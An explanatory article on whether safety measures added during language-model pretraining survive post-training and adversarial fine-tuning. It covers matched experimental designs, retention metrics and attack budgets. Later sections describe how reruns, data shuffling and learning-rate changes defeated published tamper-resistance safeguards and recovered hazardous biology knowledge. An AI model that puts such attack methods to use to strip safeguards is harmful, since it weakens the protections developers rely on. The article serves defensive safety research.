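# Testing whether pretraining safety gains survive instruction tuning, RLHF and adversarial fine-tuning

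## Training stages and the ways of building safety into pretraining

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first pretrain the model on trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code, which is the longest stage of training. Shorter stages then turn it into an assistant that answers questions and declines dangerous requests. Most safety work happens in these later stages, but some researchers change the pretraining text instead. They delete documents on a dangerous subject, rewrite hateful pages, or add documents in which AI systems behave well. The resulting models often do better on safety tests straight after pretraining, but further training by the developer, and sometimes by outsiders, can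 undo the gain.

### The life of a model

Few developers publish a full training recipe. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The amounts below are for the family's reasoning model with 32 billion parameters (weights).

| Stage | What the model trains on | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic papers, code | 5.5 trillion tokens |
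| Midtraining | The best of that text, plus mathematics, code, question answering and instruction data | 100 billion tokens, in each of two parallel runs |
| Long-context extension | Long documents mixed with midtraining data | 100 billion tokens |
| Instruction tuning (SFT) | Requests with good answers | 2.25 million examples |
| Preference training (DPO) | Pairs of a better and a worse answer | 200,000 prompts |
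| Reinforcement learning (RLVR) | Problems and chat prompts, with a checker that scores each answer | about 105,000 prompts |

In pretraining the weights start from random values, and training lowers a single quantity, the loss:

−Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the actual next token. It doesn't distinguish useful text from harmful text. A model learns some virology by learning to predict virology papers well, and it learns insults the same way. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text rather than answering it, so it may follow a question with more questions of the same sort.

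Midtraining comes next. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term "lacks a standard definition" and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually smaller than pretraining and larger than post-training. A survey, *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026), calls the phase annealing and counts it as the end of pretraining. In *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025) say that the phase changes the quality of the data, the schedule for the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and the length of text that the model can handle at once. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and written-out reasoning into midtraining, so their base model has already trained on something like assistant conversations. Safety tests of such a base model therefore do not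 measure the effect of raw web text alone.

Everything after this point is post-training. Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), keeps the next-token objective but trains the model on requests followed by good answers. The model learns the form of a conversation and, if the developer supplies examples, when to refuse. In the Olmo 3 mixture, about 86,000 examples (just under 4%) come from safety datasets.

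Preference training works by comparison. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model that predicts those choices, and the language model then trains to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it minimises

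−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage, σ is the logistic function, and β is a constant that controls how far π can move from π₀. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The preference pairs need not express anybody's values. For the Olmo 3 reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues took preferred answers from a strong model and rejected ones from a much weaker model, chiefly to improve reasoning.

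In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several answers to each problem instead of copying example answers, and a checker scores each one. A mathematical answer scores 1 if its result matches the reference and 0 if not, while a program scores the share of test cases it passes. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely, in proportion to the difference, called the advantage. The prompt count in the table understates the size of this stage because the model generates its own training text, averaging more than 10,000 tokens per answer for the reasoning models. Two choices in Olmo 3 matter for whatever safety the earlier stages built. The prompts for this stage cover instruction following, mathematics, coding and general chat, with no safety category. The developers also drop the usual penalty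 for moving away from the starting model, which leaves the updates less restricted.

Post-training uses far fewer tokens than the earlier stages. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that SmolLM3, another open model, was trained on 8 trillion tokens in pretraining, 3.2 trillion in the phases that the paper groups as midtraining, and 37.5 billion unique tokens in post-training, about 0.3% of the earlier total.

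After a developer releases a model, others may train it further. A company may fine-tune it on internal documents, or a hobbyist on fiction. Full-parameter fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes less compute because it freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of the weight matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, the correction is a product BA, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is small. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The model then uses W + BA in place of W, so its behaviour can change considerably even though W does not. Fine-tuning runs can also be short. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) uses LoRA with 2 to 10 million tokens to teach a model one narrow task.

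### Changing the text

The argument for acting during pretraining is that later safeguards don't reliably remove a capability or block its use. Refusal training steers a model away from a capability without deleting it. Machine unlearning tries to delete the capability afterwards, but a few steps of hostile fine-tuning bring it back. Developers who keep a model on their own servers can screen its inputs and outputs, but attackers still find jailbreaks, prompts that get past the screen. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) conclude from these failures that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. The failures are a reason to try pretraining measures, but they are not yet evidence that those measures last any better.

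The most direct measure is to remove documents on a dangerous subject from the pretraining data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, do this for biology relevant to weapons. Such a filter would remove a paper on how H5N1 influenza came to spread through the air between mammals but keep a page on photosynthesis. A keyword list flags suspect documents with little computation, and a small classifier can then review them and restore the harmless ones. Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens instead, because models can learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from stray phrases in English documents. Their method either leaves the flagged tokens visible as context but excludes them from the loss, or replaces them with a placeholder.

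Removing toxic text looks similar, but its target is vaguer because abuse and incitement can appear in text on any subject. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) use two classifiers to score web pages from 0 to 5 for harm and take the higher score. The strictest version of the filter keeps only pages that score 0, so it removes a forum thread full of racial insults as well as any page that either classifier rates as even mildly suspect.

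That loses information, so the same team also uses a language model to rewrite harmful text with added context, at a scale of 100 billion tokens. For example, one source page is a bare caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, followed by website clutter. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture, and a parent explains what lynchings were and why people did such things.

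Maini and colleagues add refusals for the worst pages, those scored 4 or 5. For example, they turn a text about malware into a dialogue in which a user asks for malware and an assistant declines, explains why and, where it can, offers an alternative. They vary the speakers' names and occupations, and turn some of the dialogues into essays on the ethics of the request. SFT does something similar later, but here the refusals appear among ordinary documents, starting early in training.

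Tagging keeps harmful text in the corpus but marks it. For example, an extremist post stays in, with a special warning token scattered through it at about 5% of positions. The model learns to predict this token near harmful content. When the model generates text, a modified search can then drop, at each step, the half of the candidate continuations after which the warning token is most likely. This part of the protection is in the search procedure rather than the weights, so anyone who runs the model with ordinary sampling doesn't get it.

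The last kind of measure adds documents in which AIs behave well. A news report might describe an AI that has to design its own successor and follows the developers' specification rather than its own preferences. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) generate such texts as research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction, which make up about 1% of the training tokens. They worry that a model trained on many stories of treacherous AI will behave treacherously when a prompt casts it as an AI. They use the term "alignment prior" for the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on in that role. Baines and colleagues study alignment midtraining, a version that developers can apply to a finished base model. It uses pretraining-style documents about rules or motives, without the user-and-assistant format of SFT data.

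Whichever safety measure developers use, they must also choose when to introduce it. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduce rewriting, refusals and tags at the start of a 600-billion-token run, after 20% of it, or after 60%. They reason that later fine-tuning may erase the effect of safety data introduced only at the end, while introducing it too early or too strongly may make the model less helpful.

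These measures target a model's knowledge (what it can state or do) or its propensity (what it tends to do when it has the choice). Deleting virology papers targets knowledge, and it succeeds if the model cannot give the right answer even when it tries. Refusals, rewritten pages, tags and stories about good AIs target propensity, so the model may know how malware works and still decline to write it. Toxicity filters also mostly target propensity, since being abusive takes little precise knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works differently on the two, so a result for one should not count as evidence about the other.

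### From the base model to the user, and to the attacker

Almost all users interact with models that have gone through SFT, preference training and often reinforcement learning, and each of these stages adjusts the weights that pretraining set. The network has no protected region for what it learned first. Using much less data in post-training doesn't guarantee that earlier training will survive. Baines and colleagues report that tens of thousands of conflicting tokens outweighed 190 million tokens of midtraining.

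A safety gain from pretraining can disappear during later training in at least three ways. Later training may push the model back towards its old behaviour. The post-training data may contain the material that a filter removed from the pretraining data. Or the model may stay as safe as it was while an otherwise identical model without the safety measure catches up, because ordinary post-training also teaches refusals. In that case the developer has gained nothing from the measure, at least on the tests used. A drop in the safety score after post-training may also come partly from a change of test. A base model does not answer requests, so Maini and colleagues turn harmful requests into unfinished texts for it to complete, whereas the finished assistant is tested on ordinary requests.

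The developer's own post-training is the mildest test of whether a safety gain survives, because the developer wants to keep the gain, chooses the data, and can rerun a stage that has done damage. If the gain is lost during post-training, it never reaches ordinary users.

A user's harmless fine-tuning is less predictable, because the user doesn't intend to weaken the safeguard and may not test for safety. Maini and colleagues simulate this by training their finished assistants on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, and O'Brien and colleagues do so with WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia text. Neither dataset is related to the safeguard, so any damage is a side effect. Testing at this point can also reveal a difference that the previous test missed, since two assistants may refuse equally often when the developer finishes training them but differ widely after a little mathematics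 training.

An attacker fine-tunes a model to remove its safeguard. The attacker chooses data for that purpose, such as the kind of biology papers that the filter removed, tries several settings and keeps whichever works. Whether the safeguard survives always depends on how much effort the tester allows, since a model that withstands a hundred steps of such training may fail after a thousand. A safeguard that fails under harmless fine-tuning will also fail against an attacker.

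How much the attack matters depends on who holds the weights. If the developer keeps them on its own servers, outsiders can send prompts and perhaps use a fine-tuning service on the developer's terms. The developer can monitor the traffic, close accounts and replace the model. It loses these controls with open weights, which it publishes for anyone to download. People can then change the model on their own machines, remove any filter that came with it, and keep their copies when the developer withdraws the original. O'Brien and colleagues note that fine-tuning consistently undid existing tamper-resistant safeguards, most of them post-training methods, within several hundred steps or fewer. If someone tries to remove an open model's safeguards, the only protection left may be what pretraining did or did not put into the weights.

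Fine-tuning attacks are also useful for evaluating closed models. If a determined effort to bring out a capability by training on the right data fails, that is strong evidence that the model lacks it, which refusals alone cannot establish.

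## Comparing intervention and control models after identical post-training

Post-training also teaches good behaviour, so an assistant's good behaviour is weak evidence that a safety measure from pretraining still has any effect. Researchers therefore train a second model without the measure, put both through the same post-training, and compare them after each stage.

### The matched design

The simplest experiment compares two models. The researchers take one training corpus, make a second version that differs only in the safety measure, and train a model on each with the same architecture, settings and number of tokens. The model with the safety measure is the intervention model, and the other is the control model. The researchers test both as base models, then give both the same instruction tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning and any later fine-tuning, testing them again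 after each stage. This takes more effort than testing only at the end, but it lets the researchers distinguish a measure that never worked from one whose effect disappeared in post-training.

Pretraining two models is expensive. Tice and colleagues put the cost of each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models at about $35,000. It is cheaper to fork a single run, which means copying a partly trained model and continuing to train each copy on different text. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, forked a 1-billion-parameter model after about 49 billion tokens. They trained six copies, each on 500 million tokens from a different source: two kinds of web text, mathematics, synthetic educational text, prose about values and the conduct of AI models, and safety text, which pairs harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. Every copy then went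 through the same SFT on 100,000 examples and the same DPO on 60,000 preference pairs.

The copies share everything up to the fork, including chance effects from early training. However, the added text can make up an unrealistically large share of the model's training data. In this case the share was about 1%, and the effect weakened to near zero as Lu and colleagues reduced it to a few hundredths of a percent.

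The test should change as little as possible between stages, because a change of test can look like a loss of safety. Tice and colleagues put the same two-option questions about AI conduct to their base models and their finished ones. Their finished control model still chose the misaligned option between 34% and 41% of the time when they varied only the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. Sam and colleagues found that the best time to introduce safety measures depended on how the model generated text. Under ordinary sampling, the safest models were those whose safety measures began 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining, but an early start worked best under the modified search that uses warning tokens. The prompt and the search should therefore stay fixed as well.

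### The gap, and how much of it remains

Let C₁ and I₁ be the rates at which the control and intervention models misbehave after an earlier stage, and C₂ and I₂ the rates after a later one. The gap at each stage is the control rate minus the intervention rate, and retention is the later gap divided by the earlier one:

retention = (C₂ − I₂) / (C₁ − I₁)

A retention of 1 means the whole gap remains, and 0 means the two models now misbehave equally often. A negative value means the intervention model now misbehaves more often than the control model. The numbers below are an invented example.

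| | After pretraining | After post-training | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control model misbehaves | 40% | 10% | |
| Intervention model misbehaves | 20% | 5% | |
| Gap in percentage points | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| Intervention rate divided by control rate | 0.5 | 0.5 | all |
| Gap in log-odds | 0.98 | 0.75 | 76% |

The log-odds of a rate p are log(p / (1 − p)), using the natural logarithm. They fall from −0.41 to −2.20 for the control model and from −1.39 to −2.94 for the intervention model.

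The same four rates can therefore support the claim that post-training removed three-quarters of the effect, about a quarter of it, or none of it, depending on how one measures the effect. In a million requests like those in the test, the intervention would prevent 200,000 bad answers before post-training and 50,000 after it. A developer needs this difference, expressed in percentage points, to decide whether the intervention is worth its cost. The ratio shows that the intervention still prevents half of the bad answers that would otherwise remain after post-training.

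However, the ratio depends on which outcome the researchers count. If they count good answers instead of bad ones, the rates for the control and intervention models are 60% and 80% before post-training and 90% and 95% after it. The intervention model's advantage then shrinks from a factor of 1.33 to 1.06, so the effect looks almost gone instead of fully intact. The gaps in percentage points and in log-odds are the same size for either outcome.

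Log-odds are the scale closest to how a model chooses between answers. The model gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores is the log-odds of picking one answer over the other. If post-training lowers the log-odds of misbehaving by the same amount in two models, the gap between their rates in percentage points still shrinks as both rates approach zero. In the example, post-training cut the control model's odds of misbehaving sixfold, from 2:3 to 1:9. The same cut would have taken the intervention model from 20% to 4%, leaving a gap of 6 points. So 14 of the 15 points that disappeared would have disappeared even if post-training had lowered both models' log-odds equally. The remaining point reflects the smaller reduction in the intervention model's log-odds. The calculation is approximate for a real test, because a rate averages over many questions with different odds.

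A paper that reports retention must therefore name its scale, and it should give all four rates so that readers can calculate retention on the other scales.

No scale helps once both rates are very close to zero, a problem called a floor effect. Suppose stronger post-training lowers the invented rates to 1% and 0.5%. The gap cannot exceed the control model's 1%, whatever happened in pretraining. In a test with 1,000 prompts, these rates mean ten failures and five, and two equally safe models would differ by at least that much about one time in five. Finding no significant gap would therefore be weak evidence that the effect had disappeared. Researchers can use more prompts, choose harder ones, or fine-tune both models further until they fail more often.

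Knowledge tests have a higher floor because a model can score points by guessing. O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of their filter with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that uses harmless biology knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Each question has four answers, so random guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore gave three other models the answer options without the questions, and discarded the 405 questions that all three still got right. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored about 43% and the filtered models about 34%. Random guessing would score about 18 points below the unfiltered model, so the 9-point gap is about half the largest drop the test could show.

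Retention also breaks down when the earlier gap is close to zero, since dividing by almost nothing gives a huge or meaningless number. This was the situation after SFT in the experiment by Lu and colleagues, where the copy trained on safety text refused harmful requests no more often than the copy trained on web text. They therefore measured the change in each arm. If R₁ is a model's refusal rate after SFT and R₂ its rate after the next stage, then

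erosion = R₁ − R₂

protection = erosion of the web copy − erosion of the safety copy

Protection is the later gap in refusal minus the earlier gap, so it can be calculated even if the earlier gap is zero. DPO lowered refusal by 32.2 points in the web copy and 24.0 points in the safety copy, so protection is 8.2 points. In the invented example, protection would be −15 points because the gap fell from 20 to 5.

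*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a measure closer to retention, called "safety persistence". This is the share of a safety gain, relative to a model trained only for helpfulness, that remains after a second round of training for helpfulness. The gain came from post-training, so the results do not show how well gains from pretraining last.

### Other differences between the arms

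The gap between the intervention and control models shows the effect of the safety measure only if no other difference between them could also produce it. Filtering introduces such a confound, because a model whose corpus has lost 9% of its documents would train on less text. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for slightly more than one pass through the data, to match the control model's 550 billion tokens. Tice and colleagues, who filtered out text about AI, repeated some of the remaining documents to fill a budget of 500 billion tokens with 453.5 billion distinct ones. Repeating text equalises the amount of training but not the variety of the text. Adding documents creates the opposite imbalance. The models that Tice and colleagues trained on synthetic documents saw about 5 billion tokens on top of the 500 billion. Baines and colleagues avoided this by training their control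 model on an equal number of tokens from unrelated documents.

A safety measure may also make a model less capable in general. This can look like safety, because a model that has learned less about everything will also do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues checked for this with 53 subjects unrelated to biology from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. They tested high-school and college biology separately to see whether the filter had damaged harmless knowledge close to its target.

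Low capability pushes a model's answers on behavioural tests towards random choice, which can make the model look better or worse. Tice and colleagues' filtered model scored higher for undesirable traits on a personality test than their unfiltered model. They attribute this to the filtered model's poor grasp of how an AI system should behave, which brought its answers closer to chance. Their model trained on documents about well-behaved AI averaged 45% across seven capability benchmarks, against 49% for the control model. This lower capability can hardly explain the main result, a fall in misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, because random choice between two options would have pushed the rate towards 50%.

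The intervention and control models may have seen different amounts of text in the test's format. A biology filter might remove many exam questions along with the dangerous facts, leaving a model that handles multiple choice badly. To rule this out, O'Brien and colleagues trained their control model and one filtered model on 98,764 more multiple-choice documents, after removing anything their keyword list flagged. Both models' biology scores rose by about 2 points, and the gap between them barely changed, from 9.7 points to 9.8. Tice and colleagues included a billion tokens of multiple-choice material in every model's midtraining. They also asked each question with its options in both orders, since small models often favour an option for its position.

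A more serious problem arises when the test resembles the added documents. Tice and colleagues wrote about 2,800 documents on well-behaved AI for each of 2,671 test questions, so a model could do well by remembering the documents. They therefore held out another 1,503 questions, drawn from a textbook, and wrote no documents for them. Alignment documents reduced misaligned choices on both sets. Documents about misbehaving AI raised the rate from 45% to 51% on the questions with matching documents but left it at 40% on the held-out questions. Without the held-out set, that effect would have looked more general than it was.

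The control is only partial, because the same language model wrote both sets of questions in the same two-option form, and both concern an AI facing a dramatic choice. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) used tests much further from the training documents, including ordinary chats and tasks that a model does with tools. It reports that the gap between the arms closed as the tests moved away from the documents.

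Overlap can also be accidental. Lu and colleagues found that their safety text shared prompts with one of their refusal tests, and removed the shared prompts before calculating protection. They also checked their scoring program, which counted an answer as a refusal if one of ten phrases, such as "I cannot", appeared near its start. A model can apologise and then comply, so they compared the program with a separate classifier that did not rely on these phrases. The two agreed on 97–99% of answers. On the same answers, protection was 8.2 points when scored by the classifier and 9.3 points when scored by phrase-matching.

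### Extra arms

Researchers often add safety documents near the end of pretraining, which makes it hard to tell whether an effect comes from the documents' content or from the model seeing them last. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which trained a finished base model on documents about compassion, acknowledges that such data may be more salient because the model learned it last. It also says that its results may instead understate the effect of mixing the same documents in throughout pretraining.

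Training another model on the same documents at a different time can help show whether timing matters. Lu and colleagues trained one copy on filtered web text and then safety text, and another in the reverse order. Only the copy that saw the safety text last was protected, so position was part of the cause in their experiment. Tice and colleagues compared documents spread throughout pretraining with documents in the last 1% of it. Before post-training, the model with late documents chose the misaligned option 1% of the time, and the model with documents throughout chose it 9% of the time. After post-training, the rates were 15% and 13%. Comparing only the base models would have favoured late placement, although most of its advantage came from recency or something else that post-training could undo. The model with documents throughout had also seen about ten times as many of them, so the two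 models differed in dose as well as timing.

Training a control arm on documents with the opposite content shows whether a model has learned from the conduct in the documents or only from their subject. OpenAI trained one arm on documents about AIs that behave well, another on documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third on no such documents. On the chat tests, the first two arms both did at least as well as the third. The OpenAI researchers suggest that reading about alignment may have made the topic more salient to the model, however the AIs in the documents behaved. Without the second arm, they could have attributed the result to the examples of good behavior.

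The arm without documents also missed about 340 million tokens of training, so extra training of any kind is another possible explanation. Neutral documents on the same subject would separate the two. These might describe how companies build and sell AI systems, without showing the systems behaving well or badly. Comparing the neutral arm with an ordinary control trained on the same number of tokens measures the effect of the subject, and comparing the arm with good examples with the neutral arm measures the effect of the conduct. Lu and colleagues included a similar arm, the copy trained on prose about values and model conduct. It gained little or no protection, which suggests that the subject alone was not enough in their case.

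Models trained on opposite content should not replace the ordinary control. Baines and colleagues trained some models on documents about obeying a charter and others on documents about maximising profit, but kept a third group trained on neither. Comparing the two opposite groups helps detect whether the documents have any influence, but it overstates what a developer would gain from adding good documents, because the developer's alternative is to add nothing or to add ordinary text.

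The effect of post-training content needs to be tested separately. The SFT mixture that Tice and colleagues used contains more than 100,000 safety examples. These help the control model catch up, so the remaining gap is what the pretraining intervention adds to that particular safety training. Tice and colleagues point out that the examples mostly concerned misuse and toxic requests, whereas their tests concerned deception and power-seeking. The control model might have caught up further if the examples had covered deception.

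The alternative is helpful-only post-training, which teaches a model to be useful without teaching it to be safe. OpenAI gave all three arms SFT and RLVR on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, and left out safety training because it could have strengthened or masked the effect of the documents. But developers train their assistants for safety, so the size of a gap under helpful-only training does not predict its size in a product. Using both kinds of post-training is most informative. If a gap remains after helpful-only training but disappears under the full recipe, safety training has probably made the pretraining measure redundant. If it disappears under helpful-only training, post-training can remove it without any safety content.

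### What "identical" post-training leaves open

Training the intervention and control models on the same examples, in the same order and with the same settings, may not suit both equally well. For example, a learning rate that is right for the control model may be a little too low for the intervention model. The intervention model will then change less in post-training and keep more of its earlier behaviour, so its safety gain will look durable only because the model learned less.

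Wang, Wu and Lyu (2025) show in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that small changes to the training settings can reverse a conclusion about which pretraining data are better, because the best settings depend on the data. They recommend judging each dataset under settings tuned for it. Their experiments cover pretraining, but the same reasoning applies to post-training when the intervention and control models start from different weights. A researcher who tunes post-training separately for each model should spend equal effort on both and tune for something other than safety, such as equal performance on a test of instruction following. Otherwise the tuning could create a difference in safety between the models.

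A simpler check is to compare how much each arm learned. Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two of their model copies to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. Both learned the task equally well, but the copy trained on safety text lost far less of its refusal behavior, so slower learning of the task does not explain the difference.

Some stages cannot be identical. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, so two arms that start from the same problems soon train on different text. In DPO, the frozen reference is usually each arm's own SFT model, so the same preference pair can push the two arms by different amounts. The arms share a procedure, and any difference in the resulting data is part of the measured effect. This is reasonable if a developer would use the same procedure either way, but it makes the cause of a surviving gap harder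 to find.

A gap between intervention and control models under one post-training recipe may not appear under another. Baines and colleagues report that their charter documents raised charter-following by 34% over the control model when the last stage was supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8% when it was reinforcement learning without written-out reasoning. Researchers can check for this by changing the recipe in the same way for every model. Lu and colleagues changed the learning rate and the preference data, and repeated the experiment on a second family of models. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* compares four starting models at two values of the DPO constant β and finds that safety gains largely persisted in every case.

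### Error bars and repeated training runs

A number called the seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the documents. Two runs on the same corpus with different seeds produce models that behave somewhat differently, so the intervention and control models can differ even if the safety measure has no effect.

The error bars in a paper may measure something other than variation between pretraining runs. Tice and colleagues asked each question in eight forms, combining four wordings with two orders of the options, and their error bars give the standard error across those eight. These bars show how much a score depends on phrasing for one fixed set of weights. More phrasings would make the estimate for that model more precise, but they would not show how a second pretraining run would have scored. The bands around the fine-tuning results of O'Brien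 and colleagues likewise show variation across four attacks on a trained model, with no repeat of its pretraining.

Suppose, as another example, that repeated runs of one recipe produce misbehaviour rates with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of √2 × 3, or about 4.2 points, so two runs of the same recipe would differ by more than 8 points about one time in twenty. A gap of 20 points would clearly exceed this variation, but a gap of 5 would not. With an observed later gap of 5 points, the true gap could be anywhere from −3 to 13, and retention anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7, even if the earlier gap of 20 were exact. Adding test prompts would not reduce this uncertainty, but using three runs per arm would lower the standard deviation of the gap to about 2.4 points.

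Few researchers can afford to repeat pretraining with several seeds, so some repeat only the less expensive stages. Lu and colleagues ran SFT, DPO and the tests with three seeds. They calculated protection within each seed, which can cancel noise shared by arms with the same seed, and then measured its spread across seeds. Protection was 8.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.9. This shows that the result does not depend on one lucky round of post-training, but the standard deviation does not include variation from training the copies on their 500 million tokens again.

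Tice and colleagues had one pretraining run per arm and say they could not afford more. They cite research that found training to be surprisingly stable across seeds, and they report scores at several points during midtraining, but those points all come from the same run and cannot replace a second one. The lack of repeat runs may not matter much for the largest differences, since seeds alone are unlikely to produce a 36-point gap between two base models. But the 2-point difference between early and late placement after post-training could easily be noise.

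## Setting the attacker's fine-tuning budget in a tamper-resistance test

Tamper resistance is how far a safeguard holds when someone changes a model's weights or internal activations. Researchers can give the intervention and control models identical post-training because the developer decides what that training is, but an attacker follows no fixed procedure. With enough time, data and attempts, an attacker could teach a model anything its pretraining left out. Researchers therefore measure tamper resistance against a stated attack budget, which is the data, training steps, computation, tuning attempts and skill that the tester allows the attacker.

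*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares a tamper-resistance test with the certification of household safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand 15 minutes of attack by an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools. The rating does not cover longer attacks or other tools, and a buyer can see both limits.

### What a claim has to state

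Each fine-tuning step processes a batch of text sequences and updates the model's weights once, so the total amount of text is the number of steps times the batch size times the sequence length. The number of steps means little without the other two. For sequences of the same length, 1,000 steps with a batch size of 1 involve less text than 20 steps with a batch size of 64. The number of unique examples also matters, since a model can train on a small set many times without learning anything beyond it.

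Two attacks that use the same amount of text can differ in strength. If the learning rate is too low, the weights hardly move in the steps allowed, and if it is too high, training can ruin the model. A good rate for full-parameter training may be a poor one for LoRA. Testers should report which rates they tried with each method, how many runs they made, and whether the published result is the average or the best. They should also describe the data, because a model will probably learn more per token from papers that experts chose for one subject than from a loose collection.

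A claim of tamper resistance also needs to define a successful attack. Making a model comply with every harmful request achieves little if the model then writes nonsense. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a standard set of attacks and tests for open models, therefore counts an attack only if it lowers the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, by no more than a tenth. When Hossain and colleagues dropped this limit and searched only for the most harmful answers, full fine-tuning cut the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, an open model, from 59% to 18%. The limit is a judgement, since someone who wants a model for one narrow purpose might accept a larger loss. Harmfulness rose further when they relaxed the limit to a fifth.

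O'Brien and colleagues report most of these details for the attack on their filtered models. They trained for up to 10,000 steps, with 16 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens per step, on 24,453 scientific papers about biology relevant to weapons. They made two full-parameter runs and two LoRA runs, reported a single learning rate, and plotted the mean of the four runs. An attacker would keep the best run, so the mean understates what an attacker could achieve with this budget. The filtered models still resisted at the end of training, but O'Brien and colleagues expect that other attacks could bring out more weapons-relevant knowledge.

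A fine-tuning budget also limits only one kind of tampering. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations without training it, and with far fewer resources.

### Why one failed attack proves little

Qi and colleagues re-examined two safeguards that developers add after pretraining. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks so that real ones make little progress. Rosati and colleagues introduced Representation Noising, which pushes a model's internal representations of harmful text towards random noise.

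The TAR model, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio, the level of random guessing. In the original evaluation, two of three fine-tuning attacks failed completely and the third raised the score only to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with different random seeds. The best run of each attack scored above 60%, close to the model's score before the safeguard.

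The original test program for Representation Noising never shuffled the fine-tuning data and had no other source of randomness, so rerunning it would have given the same reassuring result every time. With shuffling, the attacker's best run out of five made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one at two of the three learning rates.

Repetition matters because a single failed run is weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. An attack that works in one run out of five has an 80% chance of failing when a tester tries it once, but a 67% chance of succeeding at least once when an attacker tries it five times. Even five failures in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an attack that works 45% of the time.

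Other small changes weakened the safeguards. The attacks became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced the original training programs with a widely used public one, or changed the learning rate schedule. Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves found that a LoRA attack largely broke TAR, but they did not emphasise this in their security claims. Plots of the training loss suggest that TAR made the first steps of fine-tuning so unstable that they damaged the model. Attacks that avoided this instability met much less resistance.

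Some of the dangerous knowledge in an early version of the TAR model could be recovered without fine-tuning. The model's score on questions testing that knowledge rose from about 25% to over 45% when Qi and colleagues asked them in a chat format and read the answer from the whole reply. A later version no longer had this weakness but often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?". It also solved only 5% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, against 74% for the original model. A test of dangerous knowledge alone would have missed this damage.

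Papers on defences have also claimed much more durability than independent tests support. Tamirisa and colleagues described resistance to hundreds of steps in one version of their paper, while Qi and colleagues attribute to them a claim of 5,000. According to a review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. In tests by other teams, the best of those defences lasted several hundred steps.

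### How large the tested budgets have been

O'Brien and colleagues compared their attack with those in ten earlier works on language models of at least a billion parameters. In one of these, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) attacked models that had undergone unlearning or safety fine-tuning. In another, Łucki and colleagues (2024) attacked unlearning methods. The last column of the table below gives the batch size multiplied by the number of steps.

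| Test | Most unique examples | Largest batch | Most steps | Steps × batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

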